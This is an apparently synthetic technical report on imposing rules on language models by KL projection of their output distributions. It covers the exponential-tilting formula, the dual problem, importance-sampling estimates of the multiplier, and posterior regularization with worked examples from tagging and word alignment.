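# Imposing rules on language models by projecting their output distributions

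## Language models as distributions, and rules as constraints on them

Projecting an output distribution is a method for making a language model obey a rule. A language model produces text partly at random, so every possible answer has some probability and the same question can get a different answer each time. A designer who wants fewer threats can set a condition on these probabilities, for instance that at most one reply in a hundred may contain a threat. Many sets of probabilities would meet this condition. The method picks the set closest to the model's original one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. The designer then trains or steers the model to match that set.

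The mathematics comes from statistics and physics and is decades older than the models. Researchers began applying it to large pretrained language models around 2020.

### A probability for every text

A language model builds a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, in light of the tokens so far, and the software draws one. A special token ends the text. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

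p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira et al., 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings. In its example, the sentence "There is always a chance" has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion, and "There is never a reason" a little under a third of that. Single texts nearly always have tiny probabilities like these, because there are so many possible texts and their probabilities must sum to one. The useful quantities are sums over large groups of texts. For example, the probability that a reply contains a threat is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that contain one.

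The base model, p₀, is the model before anyone imposes a rule. For a chatbot, p₀(x) is the probability of the reply x given the user's prompt, so the distribution changes with the prompt. A standard model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so every text also has a nonzero probability. Even a threat is possible, though it may be very rare. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) assumes that every text has a nonzero probability.

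### Averages, and two kinds of rule

To state a rule, the designer needs a feature function φ, which gives each text a number. The simplest kind gives 1 to a text that contains a threat and 0 to any other. The expectation of φ under a distribution p is its average over texts drawn from p, with each text counting in proportion to its probability:

E_p[φ] = Σ p(x) φ(x)

For a function with only the values 0 and 1, the expectation is the share of texts that get a 1. If the function assigns 1 to threats and 2% of the replies are threats, the expectation is 0.02. The sum over all possible texts is too large to compute, but the function's average over a few thousand sampled replies gives an estimate.

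Other feature functions are graded, and their averages are harder to interpret because different sets of scores can have the same average. Suppose φ rates the harm in a reply from 0 to 10 and its expectation is 0.1. Every reply might score 0.1, or 99 replies in 100 might score 0 and the other might score 10.

A rule limits the expected value of a feature φ. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) write this limit as E_q[φ] ≤ b, where b is the bound and q is any distribution that might replace the model's own.

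This form covers two kinds of rule. Khalifa and colleagues illustrate them with a model that should always write about sports and should mention a female character in half of its texts. The sports rule applies to each text separately. They write it as an expectation of 1.0, and since no text can score above 1, the average reaches 1.0 only if every text scores 1. Similarly, an expectation of 0 for threats bans them entirely, since no text can score below 0. The rule about female characters is distributional, meaning that it applies to the whole collection of outputs. No single text can break it, because it only constrains the proportion of texts that mention a female character.

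The usual way of training on rewards cannot express a proportion of this kind. If each text that mentions a woman gets a reward, the best possible model mentions a woman every time. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50% biographies about women for a version of GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019) that wrote short biographies. Women were the subject of 7.4% of its biographies before training and about 36% afterwards. The shortfall comes from the training step, since the target distribution they computed was very close to 50%.

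### Stating the rule instead of showing examples

Engineers mostly train models by example, pairing inputs with correct outputs and adjusting the model until it reproduces them. Constraint methods are declarative. The designer specifies conditions the outputs must meet, without giving examples of correct behaviour, and leaves an algorithm to find a model that meets them.

A simple rule can correct a model's output without changing its parameters. *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) describes a small statistical model, trained on 30 labels, that splits bibliographic citations into fields such as author, title and date. In one citation, the model labelled the first words of a thesis title as part of the author's name, and the "C" in "C programming language" as an editor. With the added rule that the field can change only at a punctuation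 mark, the same model labelled the whole citation correctly. Other rules in the paper state that quotations appear only in titles and that a citation starts with an author or an editor.

People often know such things before they have labelled any data. Someone who builds a part-of-speech tagger already knows that nouns are more common than conjunctions, and Mann and McCallum (2010) point out in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* that labelling sentences by hand is an indirect way to give the model this information. Keeping the rules separate from the model also lets a designer add one to a finished model without retraining it, as Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012) emphasize in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*.

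A rule may be slightly false. Chang and colleagues report that some correct labellings violated some of their rules, and their method penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. A more important problem for language models is that some rules depend on judgement. A computer can check directly whether a text contains the word "Paris", but whether a reply is a threat must be judged by a scorer, which is typically a classifier trained on labelled examples. The examples are then used to train the scorer instead of the language model, and the rule applies to whatever the scorer counts as a threat, even when the scorer is wrong.

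### What KL divergence measures

The method needs a measure of how far a candidate distribution q has moved from the base model. KL divergence supplies one:

KL(q‖p₀) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p₀(x) )

To compute the I-divergence of q from the original distribution, one divides each text's new probability by its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over texts drawn from q. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, notes that this average is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value.

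A case with two outcomes makes this concrete. Let the base model threaten the user in 10% of replies and behave in the other 90%, and let q cut the threats to 1%. With natural logarithms:

KL(q‖p₀) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.071

KL(p₀‖q) = 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144

The second figure is twice the first. If q removes threats entirely, KL(q‖p₀) rises only to about 0.105, but KL(p₀‖q) becomes infinite, because p₀ still produces texts that q never would.

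Projection uses KL(q‖p₀), which can remain finite when q assigns zero probability to an output the base model could produce, but is infinite when q assigns positive probability to one it could never produce. The projected distribution therefore only reweights texts that the base model might have written.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives how far an outright ban moves a model's distribution when software forces the model to write in a fixed format. At each step, the software blocks the invalid tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is exactly a KL projection, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is −log Z, where Z is the probability the model had already given to the valid tokens. In the example above, Z is 0.9, and −ln 0.9 is the same 0.105. The divergence is small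 when the model had already given most of its probability to valid tokens and large when it had given them little.

Khalifa and colleagues call this quantity the "forward" KL, while *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* calls it the "reverse" KL, so readers should check the order of the arguments in each paper.

### The nearest distribution that obeys

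Khalifa and colleagues note that a model can satisfy a per-output rule perfectly by producing one compliant sentence over and over. Real training can drift in that direction. When they rewarded GPT-2 only for text that a classifier rated "very positive", with nothing to keep it near the original model, it wrote lines like "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality", which the classifier accepted.

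The central idea is to choose, from all the distributions that obey the rule, the one nearest the base model, so that nothing changes beyond what the rule requires. Suppose the base model's replies are threats, refusals and answers, in the proportions below, and the rule allows at most 1% threats.

| | Base model p₀ | Projection q | Near-total refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 10% | 1% | 1% |
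| Refusals | 30% | 33% | 99% |
| Answers | 60% | 66% | 0% |
| KL divergence from p₀ | 0 | 0.07 | 1.16 |

Both q and the refusing model obey the rule, but the refusing model is useless, and its divergence is about sixteen times that of q. The projection moves nine percentage points of probability from threats to refusals and answers, keeping the ratio of refusals to answers at one to two because the rule doesn't constrain it.

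For any distribution with exactly 1% threats, the KL divergence from p₀ equals its divergence from q plus the divergence of q from p₀. Csiszar compares this to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. The divergence from q measures change that the rule did not require. For the refusing model, the sum is 1.09 + 0.07 = 1.16.

Minimal change also preserves properties of the original distribution that the designer might prefer to lose. If a feature function assigns 1 to every threat, the projection makes mild threats and credible death threats both ten times rarer, so the mixture of remaining threats is the same as before.

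### Where the idea comes from

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed assigning probabilities from partial knowledge by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, that agrees with what is known. Jaynes called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, explain that many distributions usually fit a given set of averages, and the entropy principle determines which one to use. KL projection generalizes this principle by choosing the distribution that fits the constraints and is nearest to a base model. If the base model assigns every text equal probability, the nearest distribution is also the most even one. Such a base model would be a very poor starting point for language because nearly all strings of tokens are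 gibberish. A pretrained model is a far better starting point.

In a 1975 paper that drew on earlier work by Solomon Kullback, Csiszar treated the general problem geometrically. He proved that a convex set of distributions, one that includes every mixture of its members, has at most one point nearest to a given distribution. Limits on averages always define convex sets, so a rule that sets such a limit allows at most one projection.

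Between 2007 and 2010, several groups in language processing applied the idea, mainly because labelled data was expensive. Mann and McCallum trained classifiers to match stated proportions, a method later called generalized expectation criteria. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues developed posterior regularization, which pulls a model towards the nearest distribution that meets the constraints, and showed how the rival methods are related. These methods mostly constrained distributions over hidden labels, such as the parts of speech in a given sentence.

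Khalifa and colleagues applied the constraints to the text a pretrained model writes, which is the setting this report covers. Recent papers still use the older vocabulary. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) treats condensing thousands of candidate principles into a short "constitution" for a model as a case of posterior regularization. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes one family of training methods as finding the nearest consistent distribution and then moving the model towards it.

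Most developers instead shape their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then raises the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a larger set of post-training techniques. RLHF also has a KL term that keeps the model near a reference version (*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, 2026), but the designer seeks as much reward as possible without setting a level that the outputs must reach.

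A constraint is useful because it lets us specify a level, but when that level holds only on average, a single output can still violate the rule. Ganchev and colleagues wanted a tagger to find at least one verb in every sentence, so they required the expected number of verbs to be at least one. They point out that a labelling with no verb can still have some probability, because a labelling with two verbs can make up for it. This is tolerable in a tagger, but it is more serious in a chatbot. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day under a 1% limit on threats can send ten thousand threats a day without exceeding the limit, and the harmless replies do nothing for the people who receive the threats.

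## Writing a rule as a constraint and computing the nearest distribution that obeys it

The distribution that meets a limit E_q[φ] ≤ b with the smallest KL divergence from the base model has a simple formula with one unknown number per rule, the multiplier λ. Most of the difficulty is in wording the rule well and in estimating λ when the base model's outputs rarely satisfy it.

As a running example, suppose a chatbot's reply y to a prompt x is useful with probability 0.70, a refusal with probability 0.20, mildly harmful with probability 0.08 and severely harmful with probability 0.02. The designer wants at most 1% of replies to be harmful.

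### The feature function

The constraint depends on a reply only through its feature value φ(y). In the example, φ is 1 for both kinds of harmful reply and 0 for the others. φ can be any program that turns a reply into a number. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) point out in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* that φ need not be differentiable, so a designer can use a string search, a compiler or a call to another language model.

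A feature can also depend on the prompt. In *disco*, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) describe an open-source toolkit for this kind of control and use it to stop a summarizer from inventing names. One of their features checks that every name in the summary also appears in the source document. Another checks that the summary contains at least four names, because a summary with no names would satisfy the first.

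The average of a 0/1 feature is a share of replies, so its bound is easy to understand, but mild and severe violations count the same. A graded score separates them, but limiting the average score does little to control how the scores are spread. A designer can control the spread with several 0/1 features, each testing the score against a different threshold. Smith and colleagues did something similar with models that generate protein structures. They wanted the mix of helices and strands to match that of natural proteins, so they fixed the share of proteins falling below each of up to 99 pairs of cut-offs, which controls the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. For a harm score from 0 to 10, a designer might allow at most 1% of replies above 3 and at most 0.01% above 8. Each threshold adds a multiplier to estimate.

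A rule that requires "at least" some amount fits the same form if we negate both the feature and the bound. For their rule requiring at least one verb, Ganchev and colleagues used minus the number of verbs as the feature and −1 as the bound.

### The bound

With a 0/1 feature, the designer has to decide what share of outputs should have the feature. Outside data can inform that choice but doesn't settle it. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, for children's stories about a lawyer, only 18% featured a woman. Women made up 41% of American attorneys in 2024, but the researchers set the target at 50%.

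Bounds on real-valued features are much harder to set. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization*, had this problem with a feature that penalizes a translation for neglecting source words. The penalty is a sum over the source words, so its size varies greatly with sentence length. A bound that a ten-word sentence meets easily may be impossible to meet for a sixty-word one, so no single bound suits the whole training set.

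Zhang and colleagues replaced the bound with a target distribution proportional to exp(γ·φ). They learned the weights γ together with the translation model and got better translations than with bounds. This works for translation, where the aim is general quality, but it is poorly suited to a safety rule because nobody has specified how often a violation may occur, and the learned weights don't guarantee any particular rate.

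Another solution is to rescale the feature. The same paper has a length feature that compares a translation with its expected length. For a ten-word Chinese sentence, an English translation of 12 words scores 1, one of 6 words scores 0.5 and one of 100 words scores 0.12. Because a given score means the same thing for every sentence, one bound can be used for all of them.

### Equality or inequality

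Khalifa et al. and Smith et al. require an average to equal its target. This suits a proportion that can be too high or too low, such as the share of biographies about women. It is wrong for a limit on harm, because a model that gives harmful replies 0.5% of the time would have to double that rate to meet a target of exactly 1%.

An inequality constraint changes a model's distribution only if the model exceeds the limit. Ganchev and colleagues use this form and note that two inequalities can express an equality, though this doubles the number of multipliers. The only mathematical difference between equality and inequality constraints is that an inequality's multiplier cannot be negative.

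### Rules that conflict

Several rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one rule requires at least 30% of replies to link to a source and another allows at most 20% to contain a web address. No distribution obeys both, so there is nothing to project onto. The designer would notice this conflict between two rules, but conflicts are easy to miss when there are hundreds of rules or when a program computes the features separately for each input.

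Ganchev and colleagues handle this with slack, a quantity ξ by which an average may exceed its bound, so the rule becomes E_q[φ] ≤ b + ξ. The designer can limit the total slack to an allowance ε. For a single rule, this only loosens the bound from b to b + ε. When several rules share one allowance, it goes to the rules whose loosening most reduces the distance between q and the original distribution.

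The designer can also penalize the slack instead of limiting it, by minimizing the KL divergence plus σ times the size of the slack. For every allowance ε there is a σ that gives the same result, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. The penalized problem always has a solution, even when the rules contradict each other, but the designer no longer knows in advance how far the result will exceed the bound. It seems sensible to keep a strict limit for serious harm and to use penalties for preferences about length or style.

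### Each prompt, or all prompts together

A 1% limit can apply to the replies to each prompt or to all the replies a model gives. Ganchev and colleagues wrote a separate constraint for each sentence in their collection. Kruszewski and colleagues average the constraint over a distribution of prompts and fit one multiplier, λ, to that average. Each prompt still has its own target distribution, but all of them use the same λ.

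A limit on the overall rate of harmful replies can be much weaker than the same limit on each prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten is hostile, and hostile prompts draw harmful replies half the time while other prompts never do. The overall rate is 5%. Limiting the overall rate to 1% still allows hostile prompts to draw harmful replies 10% of the time, whereas a 1% limit on each prompt reduces that to 1%. The overall limit may also fail if the mix of prompts differs from the one assumed. If half of all prompts turn out to be hostile, the overall rate rises from 1% to 5%.

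Separate limits for each prompt are stricter, but each limit needs its own multiplier, and users will send prompts that nobody listed. Smith and colleagues trained Gemma towards gender parity for each profession on a list, then tested it on six professions they had left out. The imbalance fell significantly for four and grew for the other two.

### Deriving the projection

Once the designer has settled φ and b, the nearest distribution follows from a short argument. For any λ ≥ 0, define a tilted version of the base model:

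q_λ(y) = p₀(y) exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ p₀(y) exp(−λφ(y))

Dividing by Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take any distribution q, whether or not it obeys the rule. Writing out KL(q‖q_λ) and rearranging gives

KL(q‖p₀) + λ(E_q[φ] − b) = KL(q‖q_λ) + D(λ), with D(λ) = −λb − log Z(λ)

If q obeys the rule, E_q[φ] − b is zero or negative, so the left side is at most KL(q‖p₀). The right side is at least D(λ), because KL(q‖q_λ) is never negative. So KL(q‖p₀) ≥ D(λ) for any λ, which means no distribution that obeys the rule can be closer to the base model than D(λ).

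A distribution reaches this lower limit if it equals q_λ and its average is exactly b. So the projection is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(−λφ(y))

with λ at the value that brings the average of φ down to b. Two replies with the same feature value keep their relative probabilities. Each extra unit of φ multiplies a reply's probability by a further exp(−λ), relative to the rest. Some papers write the exponent as +λφ, including those of Khalifa and colleagues and Smith and colleagues, so their multipliers have the opposite sign.

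Finding the right λ means finding the λ ≥ 0 that makes D(λ) as large as possible. This is the dual problem. The slope of D is

dD/dλ = E_{q_λ}[φ] − b

so D rises as long as the tilted model breaks the rule and falls once the tilt is stronger than necessary. The slope never increases with λ, because its own rate of change is minus the variance of φ. D therefore has no false peaks, and a simple search will find the top.

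With several rules, λ and b become lists with one entry per rule. Ganchev and colleagues solve the dual because it has only one unknown per constraint, whereas the original problem has an unknown probability for every possible text. Allowing slack subtracts ε times the size of λ from D, which weakens the tilt. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) applies the same duality to a related problem that also includes a reward. The dual function in that problem also has an explicit formula, and it is convex, so the paper minimizes it, whereas D is maximized.

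### The four replies

In the example, the base model's harmful share is 0.10, so Z(λ) = 0.90 + 0.10 exp(−λ). The rule requires

0.10 exp(−λ) / (0.90 + 0.10 exp(−λ)) = 0.01

which gives exp(−λ) = 1/11 and λ = 2.40. Z is then 10/11. Dividing by it multiplies the harmless probabilities by 1.1, while the harmful ones end up at a tenth of their old values.

| | Base model p₀ | At most 1% harm | No harm |
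|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.778 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.222 |
| Mildly harmful | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Severely harmful | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| KL divergence from p₀ (nats) | 0 | 0.071 | 0.105 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms. The two divergences depend only on the total share of harmful outputs before and after projection. Severe harm still makes up a fifth of all harm.

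The KL divergence between the base model and the nearest distribution that obeys a rule measures how unlikely the base model is to obey that rule by luck over a long run of replies. If n replies are drawn from the unmodified base model, the probability that none is harmful is 0.9ⁿ, which equals exp(−0.105n). The probability that at most 1% are harmful shrinks roughly as exp(−0.071n). These are cases of Sanov's theorem. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a 2004 tutorial by Csiszar and Shields, proves the theorem and applies it to limits on averages.

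Trying other values of λ shows how the dual works:

| λ | Harmful share | KL(q_λ‖p₀) | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| 2.40 | 1.0% | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.101 | 0.055 |

D peaks where the harmful share is exactly 1%, and its height there equals the KL cost of the projection.

Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, derive the dual of a penalty that adds σ for each unit by which an average exceeds its bound. This penalty caps the multiplier λ at σ. In the table's example, if σ is 1, λ can't exceed 1, and 3.9% of replies remain harmful despite the nominal limit of 1%. If σ is 2.40 or more, the penalty enforces the limit exactly. A designer who picks σ without knowing λ can't tell whether the limit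 will hold. Smith and colleagues penalize the squared gap instead. The gap then shrinks in proportion to the weight they put on KL divergence, as that weight approaches zero.

### Bans, and models that already comply

In a total ban, b is 0, the lowest value the average of a 0/1 feature can take. No finite λ achieves this, because exp(−λ) is always positive. As λ grows, however, exp(−λφ(y)) tends to 0 for every harmful reply and stays at 1 for every harmless one. In the limit,

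q(y) = p₀(y) / P₀(φ = 0) if φ(y) = 0, and q(y) = 0 otherwise

where P₀(φ = 0) is the base model's probability of complying. This is the base model conditioned on compliance. Someone could sample from it by drawing replies from the base model and discarding the harmful ones. The cost, −ln P₀(φ = 0), is only 0.034 nats more than for the 1% limit, although λ goes from 2.40 to infinity.

Zhu and colleagues obtain this limit for a 0/1 feature whose average must be zero, and Khalifa and colleagues prove it for rules that every text must satisfy. For these rules, Khalifa and colleagues set the probability of every non-compliant text to zero instead of using a multiplier. When they combine these rules with rules about proportions, they use a large finite multiplier as an approximation. A finite multiplier still allows some harmful replies, about five in a million from the example model with λ = 10.

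The base model may already obey the rule. If 0.5% of its replies are harmful and the limit is 1%, the slope of D at λ = 0 is 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005. The slope is negative, so D is largest at λ = 0. There is then no tilt, and the projection is the base model itself.

A separate inequality for each prompt is preferable where practical, because prompts that already draw few harmful replies keep their original distribution. A single multiplier for all prompts tilts the distribution for every prompt, including those that needed no correction. At λ = 2.40, a prompt's share of harmful replies would drop from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

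### The Pythagorean identity

The identity in the derivation holds for every λ, including the right one. For a distribution r whose average is exactly b, the term with λ vanishes. What remains is

KL(r‖p₀) = KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖p₀)

Csiszar compared this relation to Pythagoras' theorem. It lets a designer find a trained model's divergence from the projection without sampling from q. If a model has exactly 1% harm and lies 0.20 nats from the base model, it is 0.20 − 0.071 = 0.129 nats from the projection.

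If a distribution r does better than the rule requires, the equality becomes an inequality, and KL(r‖p₀) is at least as large as the sum. *Information Theory and Statistics* proves this for any closed convex set of distributions. Here, KL(r‖p₀) exceeds the sum by λ times the unused margin. For example, a total ban also satisfies the 1% limit. It has a divergence of 0.105 nats from p₀, which is the sum of 0.071 for the divergence of the projection from p₀, 0.010 for the divergence of the ban from the projection, and 2.40 × 0.01 = 0.024 for the unused margin.

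The identity also means that a designer can add rules over time without starting again from the base model. Suppose the designer has projected the base model onto one equality constraint and then adds another. Projecting the resulting model onto both constraints gives the same answer as projecting the base model onto both. According to the tutorial, KL divergence is the only member of a broad family of divergences with this property. With another member, the result could depend on the order in which the designer added the rules.

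Adding a rule can change the multipliers that the old rules need, because rules may interact. If a designer first limits threats and then asks for more replies in an angry tone, the second rule brings some threats back, and the designer has to raise the multiplier on threats. Khalifa and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that the old multipliers can be reused as they are, though these multipliers are a sensible starting point for the search.

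### Estimating λ from samples

For a language model, Z(λ) is a sum over far too many texts to compute. Khalifa and colleagues estimate λ from samples:

1. Draw N replies from the base model and compute φ for each.
2. For a trial value of λ, give reply j the weight w_j = exp(−λφ(y_j)).
3. Compute the weighted average Σ w_j φ(y_j) / Σ w_j.
4. Adjust λ until this average equals b.

This is self-normalized importance sampling. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels the unknown Z(λ). The search takes little compute because it reuses the same N replies for every trial value of λ. Errors in the scorer lead to errors in λ.

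In the example, 1,000 replies would contain about 100 harmful ones. Giving each of these a weight of 1/11 makes their combined weight 9.09 out of a total of 909.09, or 1%. The sample might by chance contain 90 or 110 harmful replies. The estimated λ would then be 2.28 or 2.50, and the true harmful share would be 1.1% or 0.9%. A thousand samples are usually enough for a limit of this kind.

Khalifa and colleagues stop adjusting λ once the squared gap between the weighted average and the target falls below 0.01, which allows a gap of up to 0.1. That may be acceptable for a target of 50%, but in the four-reply example the gap is 0.09 before any adjustment, so the search would stop at λ = 0 and would not reduce the harm at all. Smith and colleagues avoid such an arbitrary tolerance by maximizing the dual directly, with a sample average in place of Z(λ). This is a concave problem that standard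 software can solve.

No stopping rule helps if compliant outputs are rare. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values in the sample. Suppose the rule requires 99% of texts to comply, but only one in a thousand does. A sample of 100 texts will probably contain no compliant texts, and then no value of λ can bring the weighted average to the target.

A slightly luckier sample can be worse because the failure is harder to notice. Suppose one of 200 texts complies. The search finds a λ that gives that text 99% of the total weight, so the weighted average matches the target exactly, but the true compliance at this λ is about 95%. Any other property of the projected distribution, such as its typical length or topic, would be estimated from essentially one text.

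Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that reweighting needs roughly exp(KL(q‖p₀)) samples, and that a much smaller sample is not enough, provided the logarithm of q(y)/p₀(y) stays close to its mean. This condition often holds in practice. For the 1% limit on harm, the formula gives exp(0.071), or barely more than one, so reweighting adds almost nothing to the sample size that would be needed anyway. For the rule with one compliant text in a thousand, it gives about 900. Some rules violate the condition. For example, if the target for the second rule were 50% compliance instead of 99%, the formula would give 16 samples, which would almost certainly contain no compliant text.

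They also prove that, with too few samples, the self-normalized estimate can nearly always assign probability 1 to events that are rare under the target distribution. Beyond the threshold, extra samples may improve the estimate only slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the result to rare events, and part of its error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many samples.

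Sampling can also miss rare harm. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the limit is one in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 replies will probably contain no harmful ones. The estimated average is then zero, the search returns λ = 0, and the model appears to comply already. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate formula for the sample size needed for rare events. Here it gives about 10,000, enough to expect one harmful reply.

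Applying many rules at once makes compliant samples scarce, even if each rule is easy to satisfy by itself. Smith and colleagues simulated a model with k independent features, each equal to 1 half the time, and required each to average 0.8. The KL divergence from the original model grows in proportion to k, so the number of samples needed for importance sampling grows exponentially. With 100,000 samples, the estimation problem usually had no solution once k exceeded 30. In the protein work, they had 2,500 samples and could estimate the multipliers only after cutting the number of constraints from 99 to 15.

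One remedy is to sample from another distribution that complies more often, such as the same model with an instruction to follow the rule, and to correct the weights for the difference. Kruszewski and colleagues allow for this in their toolkit. Another remedy is to avoid estimating λ. The squared penalty that Smith and colleagues use needs only samples from the model during training, and in their simulations it removed most of the violation with up to 1,000 constraints. However, it produced a larger KL divergence from the base model than the exact projection requires, and the excess grew with the number of constraints.

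## Learning from constraints: posterior regularization and generalized expectation criteria

A projection gives only a formula for the distribution that obeys the rule and leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. Posterior regularization and generalized expectation criteria both build the rule into the parameters during training. Posterior regularization projects the current model, refits the model to the projection, and repeats. Generalized expectation criteria work without a projection and penalize the model when its averages differ from their targets.

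Both came from work on small labelling models, whose averages a computer can calculate exactly, and much of the theory depends on that.

### Projecting and refitting

Ganchev and colleagues' running example is a part-of-speech tagger that learns from unlabeled sentences. The model π, with parameters θ, is a hidden Markov model, which generates each tag from the previous tag and each word from its tag. Ordinary training raises the log-likelihood L(θ), the log probability of the observed sentences, where each sentence's probability is summed over all its possible taggings. This doesn't force the hidden tags to correspond to parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, so they may capture some other common pattern in the text.

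Posterior regularization subtracts a penalty from the likelihood:

J(θ) = L(θ) − min KL(q(Y) ‖ π(Y|X)), with the minimum over all q in Q

X stands for all the sentences and Y for all their tags. Q is the set of tagging distributions that satisfy the rule, so the penalty is the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the nearest one in Q.

The algorithm modifies expectation-maximization (EM), the standard way to train a model with hidden variables:

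1. Project. Keep θ fixed and find the q in Q closest to π(Y|X). The exponential formula for the projection applies, with the current model in place of p₀.
2. Refit. Keep q fixed and choose the θ that maximizes E_q[log π(X,Y)]. This is ordinary training on labelled sentences, except that every possible tagging counts in proportion to its probability under q.
3. Repeat until J stops rising.

Plain EM has the same refit but uses π(Y|X) itself where this algorithm uses q.

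J never decreases, because both steps push up the same function, F(q,θ) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ π(Y|X)). For a given θ, the projection makes F as large as any q in Q allows, and that largest value is J(θ). The refit then changes θ. It can't lower F, since F also equals E_q[log π(X,Y)] plus the entropy of q, and the entropy doesn't depend on θ. The next projection can only add to the result. In symbols,

J(θ_new) ≥ F(q,θ_new) ≥ F(q,θ_old) = J(θ_old)

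The guarantee requires that at least one distribution satisfies the rule, and it doesn't rule out getting stuck at a poor local maximum.

Posterior regularization also doesn't guarantee that the final model will satisfy the rule. Training balances the KL penalty against likelihood, and nothing enforces the rule on new sentences. Ganchev and colleagues found that the averages on new data are typically fairly close to the bound if the model has enough capacity. Where that isn't close enough, they project again at prediction time and use q instead of π.

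### Why the rule has to decompose

Their rule that each sentence should contain at least one verb requires the expected number of verbs to be at least 1. Suppose a sentence has three words and the model gives each of them a 20% chance of being a verb, independently. The expected number is 0.6. The projection doubles the odds for each word, which raises each chance to one third and the expected number to 1.

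Taggings without a verb still have a probability of (2/3)³, or 30%, down from 51%. Ganchev and colleagues note that such taggings remain possible.

They could have banned such taggings, but then each word's tag would depend on the others, because if the first two words aren't verbs, the third has to be one. To apply the ban, the model would have to track at every position whether a verb occurs elsewhere in the sentence, but in their hidden Markov model a tag depends only on the tag before it. The ban also moves the distribution further, by 0.72 nats in this example compared with 0.15 for the constraint on the average.

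The average avoids the problem because the number of verbs is a sum over positions. The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(−λφ) splits into one factor per word, and each factor can be multiplied into the model's existing factor for that word. The projected distribution q is then another hidden Markov model with the same structure. The forward-backward algorithm, which finds the probability of every tag by passing once through the sentence in each direction, works on q just as it did on π.

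The same holds for other models. If φ is a sum of terms that each involve only variables already appearing together in one factor of the model, then q has the same structure as π. Otherwise, exact projection can require far more computation than the original model. Ganchev and colleagues say that they define Q through expectations to get an efficient algorithm. So this line of work constrained the average partly for computational convenience, and nobody had concluded that designers want to constrain an average.

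### Alignments, tags and parses

Word alignment matches the words of a sentence with their counterparts in a translation. Models trained with EM tend to match each rare word with four or five words in the other language. A rare word occurs in few sentences, so the model can assign its translation probability to whatever words appear in their translations, with little loss of likelihood on other sentences. Ganchev and colleagues required each source word to match at most one target word on average. Requiring this in every alignment would mean summing over all one-to-one matchings, which no known algorithm can do efficiently.

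They trained on 100,000 English–French sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament. Without the constraint, the average entropy of a word's translation probabilities was 2.0 to 2.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among four to six equally likely translations. With it, the entropy was 0.6 bits, or about one and a half translations. No parameter of the model controls whether matches are one-to-one, so refitting had to produce one-to-one matches by changing the translation probabilities. Precision and recall also improved. In a wider comparison across six languages, the constrained models beat a more complex standard model in 9 of 12 tests.

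Part-of-speech tagging without labels can use the knowledge that a word has few possible tags. "Run" can be a noun or a verb but never an adjective. EM does not enforce this limit, and it gives most words nearly every tag some of the time. Ganchev and colleagues took, for each word and tag, the highest probability of that tag at any occurrence of the word, and penalized the sum of these maxima. The first occurrence of a word with a new tag then adds to the penalty, but later occurrences with the same tag do not.

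They compared this with plain EM and with a Bayesian method that favours sparse parameters, on English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text, with ten random starts each. Posterior regularization produced the tags that carried the most information about the true tags in all three languages. It also made the fewest errors when they mapped each hidden tag to the true tag it most often coincided with. Under a stricter one-to-one mapping, it still beat EM but did not always beat the Bayesian method.

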